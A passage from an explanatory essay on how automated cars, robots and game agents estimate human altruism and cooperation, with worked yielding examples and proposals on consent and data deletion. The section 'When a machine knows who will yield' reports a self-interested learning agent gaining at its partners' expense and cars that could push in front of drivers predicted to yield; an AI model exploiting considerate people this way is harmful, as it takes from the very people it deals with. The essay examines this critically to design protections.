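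Distrust does not seem to explain the American result, because people in the United States expected machines to be about as cooperative as humans. They felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, whereas participants in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either. The lack of guilt towards machines isn't universal, since some of McKee and colleagues' participants wrote that they felt guilty about taking points from an artificial partner that had been "too nice".

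*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of more than 90 experiments which found that people act more selfishly when some players are computers. In the paper's own experiment, three people and three programs had to contribute enough between them to avoid a likely loss. Participants did not know which players were programs but tended to assume that the programs contributed less. *The art of compensation* reports that these mixed groups were no more successful than all-human ones, even though the programs came from groups that had succeeded before. The people in the mixed groups did earn more on average, perhaps because they left more of the contributing to the programs.

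An automated car that relied on the estimate from human traffic could make serious mistakes. The considerate driver described earlier, whose λ is 0.2, yields 77% of the time when yielding delays her by 1 second and saves another driver 11. If her λ towards an automated car is only 0.05, she yields to it 39% of the time in the same situation, so the car would expect her to yield about twice as often as she did. Laboratory games may exaggerate the difference, because an automated car usually has a passenger she might care about. A sensible approach would be to estimate λ towards automated cars separately, starting from the estimate for human traffic with plenty of uncertainty and updating it from encounters with automated cars.

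The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' results. They led the 24 participants to think that the pairing worked as it had in the original experiment, partly so that knowing they were playing with a machine would not change their behaviour. The 43% improvement may therefore be smaller when people know. Wang and colleagues' results with fair agents show that knowing need not reduce cooperation, at least when the machine can talk to people first.

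### When a machine knows who will yield

An accurate estimate also lets a machine exploit considerate people. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one agent to maximise only its own score. In simulated games it scored fairly well, but the combined score of its pairs was notably lower, which the researchers attribute to gains at its partners' expense. Another agent, which was also rewarded for following the three principles and raising the pair's combined score, did better both for itself and for its partners. Exploitation gave no advantage in this game, where pushing ahead risks a heavily penalised collision, but it could on a road where cars can predict which drivers will brake.

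People who expect this have a reason to hide how considerate they are. Suppose the same driver knows that if she yields once, automated cars will record it and push in front of her three more times, each time delaying her by 1 second and saving the car only 2. Yielding now is still worth 1.2 to her, but each later intrusion is worth −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, for a total of −1.8, so she refuses. An observer who looked at her refusal in isolation would wrongly conclude that her λ was probably below 0.09, because she refused only to avoid what the cars would do with the estimate.

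When a person and a machine have the same goal, the person may instead act in ways that help the machine learn. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who tracks what a robot believes about her preferences and chooses actions partly to correct those beliefs. In one task, a simulated cook picks ingredients for a dish that the robot has to identify. The robot became more confident of the right dish with this model than with three other methods. The cook's choices needed to be fairly consistent (measured by β), but not perfectly so. At β = 0.5 the robot never settled on an answer, and at β = 10 it ended up less sure of the right dish than at β = 5.

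Li and colleagues used only simulated people, who had no reason to mislead the robot. Even honest teaching can distort an estimate of altruism. If Anna passes Ben extra onions to show a robot that he needs them, an observer who doesn't account for her teaching will overestimate how much she cares about him.

Designers could reduce the risk of exploitation by not using a person's estimated altruism to decide how much her interests count. At the crossing, a car with a fixed λ of 1 that slows down early lets the driver through whenever she has more to lose, however considerate she is. This protects her only partly, because a car that is 96% sure she will yield may still go first when it can't signal in time. The car could also keep a record of who has waited before. Mohamed and colleagues tried a similar record in the locked-room game, and it spread the burden of pulling the lever more evenly.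 But the total payoff fell to about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents couldn't tell whose turn it was.

Limits on storing the estimates would help too. The driving studies support using an SVO angle for the next few seconds, so a car would lose little by deleting it after each encounter. Deleting it would also remove the driver's reason to refuse to yield, since yielding once could not count against her later. There is a better case for letting a kitchen robot keep its estimate, because it works with the same people every day, but it can also ask their permission. Anna could agree to the robot estimating how much she cares about her colleagues, see the result, correct it and have it deleted. She should also be able to stop her manager from seeing it.

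Consent is harder to obtain on the road, where a driver can't choose which cars observe her. McKee and colleagues' participants could at least choose not to play again with an artificial partner. Drivers would have to rely more on public rules about what cars may infer and keep. In the kitchen, asking for consent also tells Anna that the robot is watching how she treats Ben. She may then help him more than usual, so the robot should be less confident in what it learns from the first few shifts.
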